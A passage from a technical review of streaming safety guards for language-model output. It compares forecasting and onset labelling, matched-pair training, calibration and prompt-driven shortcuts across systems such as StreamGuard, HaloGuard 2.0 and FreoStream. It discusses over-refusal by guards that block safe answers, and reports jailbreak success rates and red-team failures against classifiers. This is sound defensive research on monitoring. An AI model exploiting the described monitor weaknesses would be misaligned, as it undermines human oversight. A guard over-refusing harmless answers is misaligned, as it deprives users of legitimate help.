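| StreamGuard, Gemma 3 1B | 81.3 | 92.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 5.2% |

StreamGuard misses fewer unsafe answers at every size. The small Gemma guard with transferred targets has the lowest miss rate, 3.5%. It misses fewer unsafe answers than the Llama guard of the same size, but it stops more of them late, and its share of timely alarms is slightly lower.

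The false-positive figures are close. XSTest-Response has about 368 safe answers, so the gap between the two largest guards is less than one answer. In the middle of the table StreamGuard does worse, though its base model is smaller. Lenin and colleagues report 5.4% for HaloGuard 2.0, which is designed to detect harm rather than forecast it. On this test, forecasting seems to make little difference to false positives.

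But the test is easy for a forecaster. Most of its prompts are harmless, so an accurate forecast of harm should be low from the first token. Safe answers to dangerous prompts are harder, because they may open the same way harmful answers do. Neither the false-alarm column nor the timing column shows results for them separately.

The timing test has a similar gap. It counts an alarm as on time no matter how early it comes, so it cannot detect premature stops. In 91% of the 813 answers, the marked sentence is the first sentence. A guard that judged only the prompt and raised an alarm at the first token would get a perfect score on this test.

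The 1.5-point lead in F1 is hard to attribute to forecasting either. It shrinks to 0.9 against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard, and more than half of it comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF. The guards also differ in base model and training data, and StreamGuard used the training splits of the datasets behind three of the six benchmarks. A fair test would be to train one base model twice on the same prefixes, once with onset labels and once with forecasts.

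### Who writes the rollouts

A forecast describes what a particular model would do next. If one model usually refuses after the phishing paragraph and another usually complies, the paragraph's risk depends on which model continues it. Kavumba and colleagues warn that rollout models hide the risk if they refuse too readily and make generic openings look dangerous if they comply too readily. They retrained the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard with other rollout models, and with other ways of combining the sixteen scores.

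| How the targets were made | Average F1 | On time | Missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over four models | 81.9 | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B only | 80.9 | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B only | 80.4 | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Highest of the scores | 79.0 | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Lowest of the scores | 80.9 | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

With Qwen2.5 7B as the only rollout model, StreamGuard has the same F1 as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream and almost the same miss rate. Its measured advantage therefore depends on choosing the rollout models well. Sampling 32 rollouts from two models gave an F1 of 81.1, so a larger sample did not make up for less variety. Some of the difference in false-positive rate between the two single-model versions may be due to training variation, since repeated runs varied by about 0.8 points.

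Taking the highest score can give an opening an unsafe target even when few of its continuations are harmful. If only 5% are harmful, the chance that at least one of sixteen is harmful is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%, so the opening gets an unsafe target more often than not. This version catches the largest number of harmful answers, but it also flags 50% more safe answers than the version that averages.

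The target depends as much on the model that judges the continuations as on the model that writes them. Huang and colleagues trained their own judge, CalibEval, and compared it with commercial models on answers that already had labels. GPT-5 labelled 41% of the safe answers unsafe, while CalibEval labelled 5.8% unsafe. If such errors were spread evenly, an opening that never leads to harm would get a target of 0.41 from GPT-5 and 0.06 from CalibEval, and adding rollouts would not correct this. The comparison favours CalibEval if it learned the dataset's own standard for what is unsafe, but that would also show how much the target depends on the standard the judge applies.

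### Stopping an answer for what other answers did

Suppose that 1,000 answers share an opening and 600 of them turn harmful. An accurate forecaster gives the opening a 0.6 probability of leading to harm. At StreamGuard's default threshold of 0.5, it stops all 1,000 answers, including 400 that would have stayed harmless. A perfect detector lets the opening pass and stops only the 600, when the harm begins. The forecaster stops the 400 harmless answers only because others with the same opening turn harmful.

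Those who label a beginning by where it is likely to lead can reply that real detectors can recognise harmful text only after some of it has appeared, and sometimes miss it entirely. Stopping at the opening guards against both late and missed detection.

Whether the exchange is worth it depends on the costs. Let $c$ be the cost of cutting off a harmless answer, and $d$ the extra damage if the guard stops a harmful answer later instead of now. Stopping now is better when $p\,d > (1-p)\,c$, or

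$$p > \frac{c}{c+d}.$$

If a detector would catch the phishing message within a few words, waiting does little harm. With $d$ at a tenth of $c$, the guard should stop only when the risk exceeds 0.91. For a subject where a few tokens could help someone make a weapon, $d$ might be a hundred times $c$, and a risk of 0.01 would be enough to stop. These figures are invented, but forecasting seems to suit the most dangerous subjects and those where detectors often fail. It is a poor choice for phishing or most questions about medicines.

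The two views also differ on what counts as a mistake. Before the answer has any content, a forecast can only be based on the prompt. If a dangerous prompt usually leads to harmful answers, a high score at the first token is a correct forecast. The forecast is wrong only if the score stays high after a refusal has begun. Lenin and colleagues instead count the high first score as a prompt-driven false positive if the answer turns out to be a refusal.

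Detectors also fire early in practice. For *NExT-Guard*, annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers where the harm was easy to locate. Qwen3Guard-Stream and Li and colleagues' monitor both tended to fire before that token. *NExT-Guard* treats these alarms as premature and attributes them to keywords. They could also be seen as correct predictions, since the answers did become harmful, but the onset labels behind Qwen3Guard-Stream were meant to prevent such early alarms. Telling the two explanations apart would require running the same guards on safe answers with the same openings.

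### Thresholds and calibration

The best argument for labelling openings by forecast risk is that a company can choose how high the risk must be before the guard stops an answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard lets an opening with a risk of 0.25 continue. A company that wants fewer false alarms can set the threshold at 0.9. If the forecasts are accurate, at most one in ten of the answers the guard then stops would have stayed harmless.

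Choosing the score at which a guard should interrupt an answer requires calibrated scores, which means that about 30% of prefixes with a score of 0.3 lead to harm. The company must also decide how to balance early interception against false positives. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard with well-calibrated scores that checks answers sentence by sentence and interrupts 95.0% of the harmful ones at a threshold set for early interception. A company with a strict limit on false positives would need a different threshold and would catch fewer harmful answers.

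Huang and colleagues made calibration their main aim with ProbGuard. At each step, the writing model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Most guards receive only the token it picked, but ProbGuard receives the 50 most probable candidates. For example, two answers may both continue "Phishing works" with "by", but in one of them "best" may have been almost as likely, which could be a clue to where that answer is heading.

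To make this work across models, ProbGuard turns each candidate back into text, splits it with its own tokenizer and averages the embeddings of the pieces (an embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a token inside a model). It then weights the candidates by their probabilities:

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} \bar p_{i,j}\, e_{i,j}$$

Here $e_{i,j}$ is the averaged embedding of candidate $j$ at step $i$, and $\bar p_{i,j}$ is its probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of the 50 candidates sum to one. The training targets come from sixteen rollouts of up to 512 tokens. The model that began the answer also generates the rollouts, so the forecast is about that model's own continuations. Training covers only the first 5 to 15 tokens of an answer.

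The researchers measured calibration by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the rollout estimate. After ten tokens of Qwen3-8B's answers to one set of prompts, ProbGuard scored 0.014 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.115. Because estimates from sixteen rollouts are noisy, even a perfect forecaster would score about 0.006, so ProbGuard is close to the best achievable score.

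The large gap to Qwen3Guard-Stream is less informative. A guard that detects harm should score a harmless opening near 0 even when the risk of a harmful continuation is 0.4, but the Brier score penalises that correct score. The token probabilities also explain little of ProbGuard's result. A version that received only the chosen tokens scored 0.016, and the largest difference, on answers by Llama 3, was 0.029 against 0.023. Most of the improvement probably comes from training on rollout estimates.

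ProbGuard also stopped attacks quickly. On 100 harmful requests from the benchmark AdvBench, each disguised by six kinds of jailbreak, 53.8% of attacks succeeded without a guard, 16.7% with Qwen3Guard-Stream and 0.8% with ProbGuard after only ten tokens. But all of these requests were harmful, as were ProbGuard's training prompts, and a guard that stopped every answer would have scored 0%. Huang and colleagues give no false-positive rate with either result. Good calibration on harmful prompts may not hold on ordinary traffic, where hardly any opening leads to harm.

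### Using a forecast to overrule an alarm

A forecast can also protect safe answers. *FreoStream* tries to keep streaming guards from cutting off sensitive but harmless text. For example, a guard may block an answer about preventing overdoses when it reaches the last word of "how to overdose". In FreoStream, an ordinary streaming guard, built on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, first flags the text as unsafe. A verifier then writes a short summary of what is likely to come next and reasons about the prefix and the summary together. The system blocks the answer only if the verifier also judges it unsafe. Unlike StreamGuard, it never uses a forecast to stop an answer that the guard would have let pass.

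The verifier is the same small model with extra trained weights. It runs while the answer is still being generated, which saves time, but the user may see further harmful text before the check finishes unless the application holds text back.

To build the verifier's training data, the researchers ran the larger Qwen3Guard-Stream over finished answers and kept those it flagged. They cut each answer at the point where the alarm was raised and labelled the resulting prefix safe if the answer responded to a harmless question or came from the safe part of a public dataset, and unsafe if it came from an attack or from the harmful part. GPT-4o summarised the likely continuation from the prefix alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the summary with the real continuation, and the researchers discarded poor matches. GPT-4o then wrote a line of reasoning that had to agree with the label. Of the 6,240 examples,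 2,948 are safe, so in nearly half of them the prefix set off the guard but the answer continued harmlessly.

On four sets of harmless but sensitive questions answered by GPT-4o, FreoStream reduced the average over-refusal rate from 28.4% with the original small guard to 7.2%. Without its verifier, FreoStream's rate was 28.7%, so the verifier accounts for the whole drop. Attacks succeeded slightly more often with the verifier (12.5%) than without it (12.0%). When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, over-refusal fell from 19.4% to 9.4%. One of the four test sets belongs to OR-Bench, which also supplied most of the safe training examples, but the rate fell on the other three as well.

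FreoStream also retrains the guard that raises the alarm, and this reduced successful attacks from 17.1% to 12.5%. Training computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. The researchers take the gradient $g_r$ from the verifier's examples, keep only the part that lies along the gradient $g_s$ from ordinary token labels, and add the two:

$$g = g_s + \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\, g_s$$

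Both terms are multiples of $g_s$, so the forecasting examples can change the size of each step but not its direction. Much of this gain may come simply from further training on token labels, which the larger Qwen3Guard-Stream supplied.

It is also unclear how much the forecasts contribute to the verifier's performance, because removing the verifier takes away the predicted summary, the written reasoning and the second opinion together. *FreoStream* acknowledges that poor predictions could make the verdicts less reliable, but it does not test a verifier that skips the prediction. Testing one trained on the same examples would show how much of the drop in over-refusal comes from prediction and how much from training on the 2,948 safe answers that a guard had wrongly flagged.

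## Safe continuations and matched pairs

FreoStream's verifier overrules false alarms after a guard has raised them. Lenin and colleagues tried to prevent false alarms by retraining the guard itself. Their first version of HaloGuard 2.0 relied heavily on the prompt, so it often flagged a safe answer because the question sounded dangerous. They corrected this with matched pairs, each containing a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt. Since the prompt is the same, the guard can tell the answers apart only by their content.

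### How a guard learns to judge the prompt

The first training corpus has 144,721 unsafe answers, and only 3,122 of them (2.2%) contain any safe text before the harm. The models that wrote the unsafe answers had reduced safety training and usually started on the dangerous request immediately. Every token of an answer that starts this way is labeled unsafe, including the first, when the guard has almost no information except the prompt. To score that token well, the guard has to learn which prompts tend to get harmful answers. It can then score the rest of the answer correctly without using its text.

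Lenin and colleagues conclude that a guard can minimise its loss on such a corpus by judging the prompt. That is probably too strong, because at least 45% of the answers in the harmful pool are safe, and a guard that flagged the whole pool would be wrong almost half the time. But many of these safe answers are refusals, which are easy to recognise from their first few words. If all 94,455 refusals and all the unsafe answers belong to the harmful pool, then 85% of the 169,604 answers in the pool that are not refusals are unsafe. A guard could therefore do well in training by looking at the prompt and checking whether the answer opens with a refusal, and training would do little to make it use the rest of the answer.

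In use, such a guard flags safe answers because of their prompts, before the answers have any real content. If most of the answers about phishing in its training data were deceptive messages, it might stop the answer about warning signs at the first word.

### The test on 332 pairs

Ordinary benchmarks can hide the shortcut, because a guard that judges prompts is right whenever a dangerous prompt gets a harmful answer. Lenin and colleagues therefore generated a separate test set of 332 matched pairs. In each pair, one answer turns harmful partway through and its safe twin never does. The guard handles a pair correctly if it flags the unsafe answer and lets the twin through. The researchers fixed the test set before they generated any corrective training data, and it shares no prompts with the training data. The first guard did badly (the counts follow from the published percentages):

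| Unsafe answer | Safe twin | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Passed | 46 | 13.9% |
| Flagged | Flagged | 152 | 45.8% |
| Passed | Passed | 134 | 40.4% |
| Passed | Flagged | 0 | 0% |

The guard flagged 198 of the 332 unsafe answers and 152 of the 332 safe ones, so 57% of its verdicts were right. Tossing a coin for each answer would get 50% of the answers right, and both answers right in 25% of the pairs. The guard did slightly better than chance on single answers. It did worse than chance on pairs because it gave both answers the same verdict in 86% of them.

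In any test of this kind, the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs equals the share of unsafe answers flagged minus the share of safe answers flagged:

$$\frac{46 - 0}{332} = \frac{198 - 152}{332} \approx 13.9\%$$

Pairs in which both answers received the same verdict cancel out of this difference, so 13.9 points is the full extent to which reading the answers helped the guard tell them apart.

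The empty last row doesn't support the main conclusion Lenin and colleagues draw from it, that the guard bases its verdicts on the prompt, which the twins share. They argue that a guard that read the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards, but a perfect guard never would. And a guard that used only the prompt would give both twins the same verdict every time, whereas this one separated 46 pairs. If irrelevant differences in wording had caused those splits, about half should have gone the wrong way. The chance of all 46 going the right way would be about one in 70 trillion.

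A guard would produce the same table if the answer affected its score only slightly but in the right direction. Suppose the prompt alone determines the guard's highest score on the safe twin, and harmful text in the other answer adds 0.1. With a threshold of 0.9, the guard flags both answers if the prompt brings the score to 0.9 or more, and neither if it brings it to less than 0.8. Between those scores, it always flags only the harmful one. The first guard evidently gave the answer some weight, but far too little.

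The timing of the alarms is better evidence for the shortcut. On the unsafe answers, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the onset, so at least half of those alarms were reactions to the prompt, the harmless opening or both. Since the pair test doesn't take timing into account, some of the 46 pairs counted as correct may also include a premature stop.

An intermediate version of the guard showed the same tendency on public benchmarks. In 37.4% of its false positives, it raised the alarm within the first three tokens of the answer. The score at the first token was 0.59 for answers it wrongly flagged and 0.24 for those it did not. Most of this gap presumably comes from the prompt, though a first word such as "Sure" may account for a little of it.

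The pair test cannot fully separate the influence of the prompt from that of the answer's opening. All of the test's unsafe answers begin harmlessly, but only 2.2% of the unsafe answers in training did. The guard may have learned that an answer that begins harmlessly stays harmless, which would explain some of the 134 pairs in which it flagged neither answer. A more direct test would keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. If the guard flagged the warning-signs answer when the user asked about phishing but not when the user asked about email safety, the prompt would be the cause.

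### What other guards can do without the answer

HaloGuard's builders also wrote the test for it, so an outside comparison is useful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight language models and fine-tuned five existing classifiers on the prompts together with the finished answers. They tested each classifier on 6,998 other exchanges, both with and without the answer.

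The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a classifier ranks the harmful exchanges above the safe ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.036 because only 3.6% of the test answers were harmful.

| Classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
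| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |

Four of the five classifiers reached more than half of their full score when given only the prompt. A classifier could learn the label from the prompt because, for most prompts, all seven models' answers had the same label, which was nearly always safe. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, and all seven did for 18, which leaves 491 prompts with both harmful and safe answers. These answers form loose matched pairs, since they share a prompt but differ in length, wording and author.

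Relying on the prompt leads to false positives here too. When the same four classifiers had only the prompt, more than half of the exchanges they blocked were safe. When they also had the answer, the share fell to between 36% and 42%.

Llama Guard 3, the exception, was nearly useless without the answer and the best of the five with it. Mishra and colleagues suggest that it relies on the answer because its developers built it to judge both the prompt and the answer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because WildGuard's developers did the same and WildGuard still relies considerably on the prompt. A classifier can evidently learn from ordinary training data to depend on the answer.

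The comparison is limited evidence about the shortcut. A classifier that can guess from the prompt alone may still weigh the answer properly when it has both. Mishra and colleagues also did not design these classifiers for streaming. They used one language model to label all the answers, although its labels agreed with those of two human annotators on 93% to 95% of a sample.

### Why an unsafe twin removes the clue

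Lenin and colleagues trace matched pairs to two ideas from 2020. One is counterfactually augmented data, from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. The other is the contrast set, from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* by Gardner, Artzi, Basmov and colleagues. Both use examples that differ as little as possible but have opposite labels, the first for training and the second for testing. A film review that calls the plot "gripping" might be paired with an otherwise identical review that calls it "tedious". A classifier cannot tell the two apart by the film's genre or the review's length.

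For a guard, the natural matched pair is two answers to the same prompt. HaloGuard's corrective training data is a form of counterfactual augmentation, and the 332 test pairs are a contrast set.

The training loss shows why this works. If every prompt has one safe and one unsafe answer, the chance that an answer is unsafe is one half whatever the prompt. At the end of an answer, a guard that uses only the prompt can do no better than a score of 0.5, which gives an average loss of

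$$-\tfrac12 \ln 0.5 - \tfrac12 \ln 0.5 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

When 85% of the answers are unsafe, as estimated for HaloGuard's first corpus, a guard can score every answer 0.85 without reading it and get its average loss down to 0.42. Pairing raises the loss from this shortcut, so the guard gains more by reading the answer. The guard also cannot tell paired answers apart by any feature they share, which can include length and vocabulary.

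This also explains why adding safe answers alone is not enough. Before building the pairs, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe and trained the guard on them without matching unsafe ones. The false-positive rate halved, but recall, the share of unsafe answers that the guard catches, fell by 17 points. The researchers think the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe. If so, the extra safe answers lowered the average score for a topic, which had much the same effect as raising the threshold, without helping the guard tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Training on unpaired safe answers can even make a guard rely more on topic.

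### Late harm and safe continuations

A guard needs to be trained on two kinds of answer that begin harmlessly after a dangerous prompt, because each kind corrects a different error. Some turn harmful later, like the ready-to-send phishing answer, and others stay harmless, like the warning-signs answer.

The late-onset answer mainly teaches the guard when to flag. If its opening is 60 tokens long, it gives the guard 60 examples of safe text after a dangerous prompt, all of which contradict the prompt shortcut. But if every such opening led to harm in training, the guard could learn to flag whatever follows the opening. It would then still cut off the warning-signs answer, only a paragraph later.

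Safe continuations teach the guard that detailed text after such an opening can be harmless. Alone, they don't prevent the guard from learning a different shortcut. If every harmful answer in the training data is harmful from the start, a harmless opening reliably predicts a safe answer, and the guard can learn to ignore the text that follows it. The guard would then miss the deceptive message.

| Training answers to dangerous prompts | Shortcut that still works | Resulting error |
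|---|---|---|
| Harm from the first word, plus refusals | Flag anything that does not open with a refusal | Safe explanations stopped early |
| Late-onset harm but no safe continuations | Flag whatever follows the opening | Safe explanations stopped after the opening |
| Safe continuations but no late-onset harm | Trust any answer that opens harmlessly | Late harm missed |
| Late-onset harm and safe continuations | None of these | |

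Lenin and colleagues use both kinds. About half of the unsafe answers in the corrective corpus (51.2%) open safely, compared with 2.2% in the first corpus. This alone makes the prompt a weaker clue at the start of an answer. Only 26,002 of the 106,043 corrective answers, or 25%, are harmful from the first token, so a guard that sees only the prompt should give that token a score of about 0.25. In the first corpus, under the same assumptions as before, the score for answers that do not refuse would be about 0.83. The released guard stops an answer when two consecutive scores reach 0.70, a threshold that lies between these two scores.

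The researchers credit the safe twins with removing false positives triggered by the prompt. But they did not train one guard with only late-onset answers and another with only safe twins, so it is unclear how much each kind contributes.

Guards for AI agents (language models that act through tools) use a similar design. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) generate a series of actions that first becomes unsafe at a particular action. They keep everything before that action and regenerate the rest in two safe versions. In one, the agent declines to take the risky action, and in the other, it recognises the risk and finishes the task safely. A separate harmless series uses the same tools, so the guard cannot treat a tool as a sign of danger.

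Even so, their guard raised too many false alarms. After training on 3,000 examples from this data, it classified 91.1% of the unsafe test cases correctly but only 69.3% of the safe ones. A second stage of training, which gave more weight to whichever kind the guard was classifying less accurately, changed these figures to 86.4% and 78.4%. The experiment concerns actions rather than streamed text, and the main ablation does not test the shared beginnings separately, but the results suggest that matched data alone does not produce the right balance between false alarms and misses. Builders still have to adjust that balance through the training weights or the threshold.

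### Building the corrective corpus

Lenin and colleagues started from the mistakes their guard made on an internal development set and on the six public benchmarks they also use to evaluate it. They checked 3,107 benchmark errors from an intermediate version against the constitution. Two-thirds were genuine mistakes by the guard. In 19.4% of cases the benchmark's label was wrong, and in 18.1% the benchmark followed a different policy (a few errors fit more than one category).

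They discarded the wrong labels and policy disagreements and sorted the real mistakes into types. The types included prompt-driven alarms, alarms on innocent uses of words like "crack" and "coke", answers that refuse first and then comply, subtle help with everyday crimes, and very short answers. Language models then generated new answers from starting points drawn from each type.

The resulting corpus has 52,761 safe and 53,282 unsafe answers. Every safe answer has an unsafe counterpart, which answers the same prompt with similar vocabulary and length. The two should differ only in whether they give real help towards causing harm. Because the pipeline generates the safe opening and the harmful continuation of a late-onset answer separately, the extra training weight around the onset is applied where the harm actually begins.

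The same language model writes both twins. Lenin and colleagues adopted this rule after testing an early version of the corpus in which different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins. Training on that version raised pair accuracy from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 on the six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of the discrepancy to writing style. If one model writes the safe answers and another the harmful ones, a guard can tell the twins apart by each model's style, such as frequent headings or a particular way of starting a list.

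The guard could have used style to classify the test pairs only if the two answers in each pair also differed in style. Lenin and colleagues do not specify which models wrote the test pairs, but the same pipeline produced them, so such a difference is plausible. If the styles did not differ, the guard had learned to read answers of this kind, but the skill hardly carried over to the benchmarks. Either way, a large gain on matched pairs from the builders' own pipeline is weak evidence that a guard will do better elsewhere.

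Other training sets have a related flaw. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that developers often take safe answers from models with safety training and harmful ones from models without it, so a guard may learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, they counted 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. HaloGuard's first corpus probably has some of the same imbalance, because its refusals came from models with normal safety training and its compliant harmful answers came from models with less. Using several models of each kind does not remove the correlation between safety training and the label.

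Safe twins should therefore include more than refusals. If every safe answer to a phishing question declined to help, the guard could pass refusals and flag everything else, including the warning-signs answer. Feng and colleagues point to Aegis 2.0, a dataset whose builders added 5,200 generated safe answers. Some of these refuse, while others explain the possible harm, offer a different kind of help or steer the conversation towards a safer topic. *SentGuard* also uses paired answers in training, though its main experiments do not isolate their effect.

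An independent judge checks both labels before a pair enters HaloGuard's corrective corpus. Software also searches all 12,347 answers in the six benchmarks for exact or near copies of each answer. Lenin and colleagues keep adding data from weekly rounds in which outsiders attack the system. When an attack gets past the guard, a curator marks where the harm begins, and the harmful answer joins the corpus with a safe answer to the same prompt. Without that safe answer, the guard might simply learn to avoid the prompt.

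### Averaging the two guards

Training on the pairs lowered the guard's benchmark scores. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the first guard on the corrective corpus alone, which took about an hour on two processors. In one round of experiments, the copy averaged an F1 of 69.1 on the six benchmarks, down from the first guard's 72.8. A new guard trained from scratch on the original corpus plus the pairs did little better, at 70.7.

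Lenin and colleagues explain that the corrected copy avoids many of the first guard's mistakes but squeezes its scores into a narrower range. No single threshold then separates safe from unsafe answers as well as before. Their solution was to average every weight in the two guards:

$$\theta_{\text{released}} = \tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{first}} + \tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{corrected}}$$

This is possible because the corrected copy started from the first guard's weights, so the two models have the same structure and remain fairly similar. The averaged model takes the same amount of compute to run as either guard alone.

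The released guard has an average F1 of 83.6. Its false positives on the six benchmarks fell from 1,465 to 912, or from 23.0% to 14.3% of the safe answers, and its miss rate fell from 30.2% to 19.5%. Relabelling borderline answers had only exchanged one kind of error for the other. This guard makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it is better at separating safe answers from unsafe ones. The largest gains came on the two benchmarks where most of the answers are safe replies to alarming prompts, which is where relying less on the prompt should help most.

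However, averaging loses some of the ability that the pairs were meant to teach. In an earlier round, Lenin and colleagues compared several mixtures of the two guards under the same stopping rule. They measured onset recall, which seems to be the share of answers with late harm that the guard catches, though they do not define it precisely.

| Mixture | Average F1 | Onset recall |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 81.0 | 47.6% |
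| Corrected guard alone | 76.3 | 72.6% |

The equal average raises F1 by 4.7 points but lowers onset recall by 25 points. It does better on the benchmarks because they score only the final verdict. A company that cares most about catching answers that turn harmful midway may prefer a mixture closer to the corrected guard, as Lenin and colleagues advise.

The table also complicates the case for averaging, because it shows that the corrected guard is not always worse than the one it replaced. Here the corrected guard alone scores 76.3, well above the first guard's 72.8, although it scored 69.1 in the other comparison. Its two scores may come from different rounds or stopping rules. Averaging scored higher than the corrected guard in both comparisons.

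Lenin and colleagues don't report pair accuracy, the test that exposed the shortcut, for the released guard. The 88% comes from the early corpus, in which the twins had different authors, and the 13.9% comes from the first guard. The released guard's better benchmark scores suggest that it depends less on the prompt, but they don't measure how much of the shortcut remains.

The rise in F1 also calls for some caution, because the corrective data came partly from errors on the same benchmarks that measured the improvement. Removing copies of the test answers prevents the guard from memorising them, but the new data can still concentrate on the topics and types of mistake that are common in those benchmarks, which could inflate the score. Lenin and colleagues checked a narrower problem, whether the stopping thresholds were overfitted, by choosing them on half of each benchmark and scoring the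 guard on the other half. The resulting F1 of 83.3 shows that the thresholds are not overfitted, but the corrective data still drew on errors from both halves.

Results from the multilingual version of the guard support the same conclusion. Lenin and colleagues applied the same recipe to it, again using errors from the benchmark on which they later reported results, and F1 rose from 64.9 to 83.1. This time misses fell by 76% and false positives by only 26%. They take this as a sign that the recipe can work through different mechanisms. Corrective data may also reduce whichever errors its builders collect, and removing the prompt shortcut may be only part of the effect. An independent team could settle much of this by running the released guard on new benchmarks and on matched pairs from another source.

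### Whether the guard should receive the prompt

Hiding the prompt would rule out the shortcut completely, at least where the answer does not repeat the question. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier worked this way. But some answers cannot be judged without the prompt. Lenin and colleagues point out that whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends entirely on what the user asked for.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the 2025 system with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then judges the answer together with the prompt. In their test with hired attackers, an attack counted as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. The old system had 0.01871 serious failures per thousand queries, and the exchange classifier had 0.00885.

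The exchange classifier had only 2 of the 15 failures. Because it received fewer queries, it would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time even if both systems were equally strong. A later two-stage system, which also judges whole exchanges, had 5 failures in 569,000 queries, or 0.00878 per thousand. If the two newer systems are combined, the probability of so few failures by chance drops to about 8%, although the later test used different questions and rewards. These calculations treat failures as independent, which they may not be if one attacker found several.

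The time attackers needed gives some further support. Four attacks on the old system worked on all eight questions, and the attackers reported that finding them took 27 hours on average. Only one such attack worked against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

The exchange classifier judged answers with a larger model, which made it about 50% more expensive to run. It also protected a different version of Claude, although Cunningham and colleagues do not expect that difference to matter much. A cleaner comparison would train the same model twice, once with the prompt and once without.

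We don't know whether this classifier relies on the prompt shortcut. The risk seems real, because Cunningham and colleagues applied their standard prompt classifier to prompts and answers together without training it specially for exchanges. They set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. But ordinary conversations contain few dangerous prompts with safe answers, so a guard could stay within this limit and still flag nearly all of those answers.

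That drawback may be acceptable for Anthropic's narrow purpose. The exchange classifier is supposed to block some prompts before the answer begins, and few people need a detailed reply to a question about making nerve agents. A guard like HaloGuard 2.0 covers fraud, drugs, cybersecurity and many other subjects on which safe answers to alarming questions are common and useful. It needs the prompt for the same reasons as Anthropic's classifier, but it must also be trained on safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts.

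## Whether guards need training on partial answers at all

Onset labels, rollouts and matched pairs take effort to produce. *NExT-Guard* argues that streaming guards don't need them, because the hidden states of a guard trained only on finished answers already contain signs of risk. The method leaves that guard's weights unchanged and computes a risk score for each token from its hidden states.

To judge a finished answer at its last token, a guard has to draw on evidence from the whole text, so the language model's earlier hidden states must carry that evidence. Each state is the same whether or not the rest of the answer exists yet. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, used this property to build a monitor that tracks an answer's topic, such as law or finance. They trained it on finished conversations and ran it while the language model Gemma 3 wrote its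 own answers. With well-chosen inputs, the monitor assigned 90% to 98% of the tokens to topics the user had asked about. But their training data had a topic label for every token, so the experiment doesn't show that one label per answer is enough.

A hidden state can also contain evidence relevant to harm before the guard has determined whether the answer is harmful. The state at "password" may record only that the text is about passwords, and the guard may not determine whether the answer helps people protect passwords or steal them until it reaches the end. A score based on the earlier state would then measure the text's subject more than its harmfulness.

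### From whole-answer labels to token scores

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. It learns to rebuild the hidden state from the few active features. Many features respond to a single recognisable idea, such as violence or private information.

To choose its features, NExT-Guard needs a calibration set of complete exchanges from public safety datasets, each with one label, safe or unsafe. For each exchange, it takes the highest value that a feature reaches at any token. One harmful sentence therefore counts in full, however long the harmless opening is. The method then compares these maxima between the unsafe and the safe exchanges:

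$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of feature $j$ in each group. If a feature averages 6 in unsafe exchanges and 2 in safe ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, it scores 1. A less consistent feature, with the same averages but a standard deviation of 4 in both groups, scores 0.5. NExT-Guard keeps the 32 features with the highest scores.

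In use, the risk at token $t$ is the sum of the selected features' values $f_{j,t}$, weighted by their scores:

$$c_t = \sum_{j} s_j\, f_{j,t}$$

If the two features above have values of 3 and 4 at some token, they contribute 3 and 2 to the total. The system stops the answer when the total exceeds a threshold.

*NExT-Guard* calls this "training-free", which is true only in a narrow sense. The method needs no token labels and no further training of the guard, but the guard was originally trained on response-level labels, and the method also uses such labels to select and weight features. Someone also has to train the autoencoder, though this takes only unlabelled text. The paper is inconsistent about where the autoencoder comes from. It presents the method as using public autoencoders made for the base model, but describes training one on the full-answer version of Qwen3Guard for the experiments.

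A variant of the method also generates token labels. It takes the three features that best predict the response-level label and marks a token unsafe if the whole answer is unsafe and at least one of these features is active on it. A conventional classifier trained on these labels did slightly worse than the simple weighted sum, with an average F1 of 82.0 on answers against 84.3.

Another experiment weakens the claim that the signal comes from training on finished answers. When the method used Qwen3-8B, a language model with no guard training, its F1 was still between 80 and 85 on the same three datasets. The useful features may come mostly from general language training, which would also fit the worry that they track subject matter.

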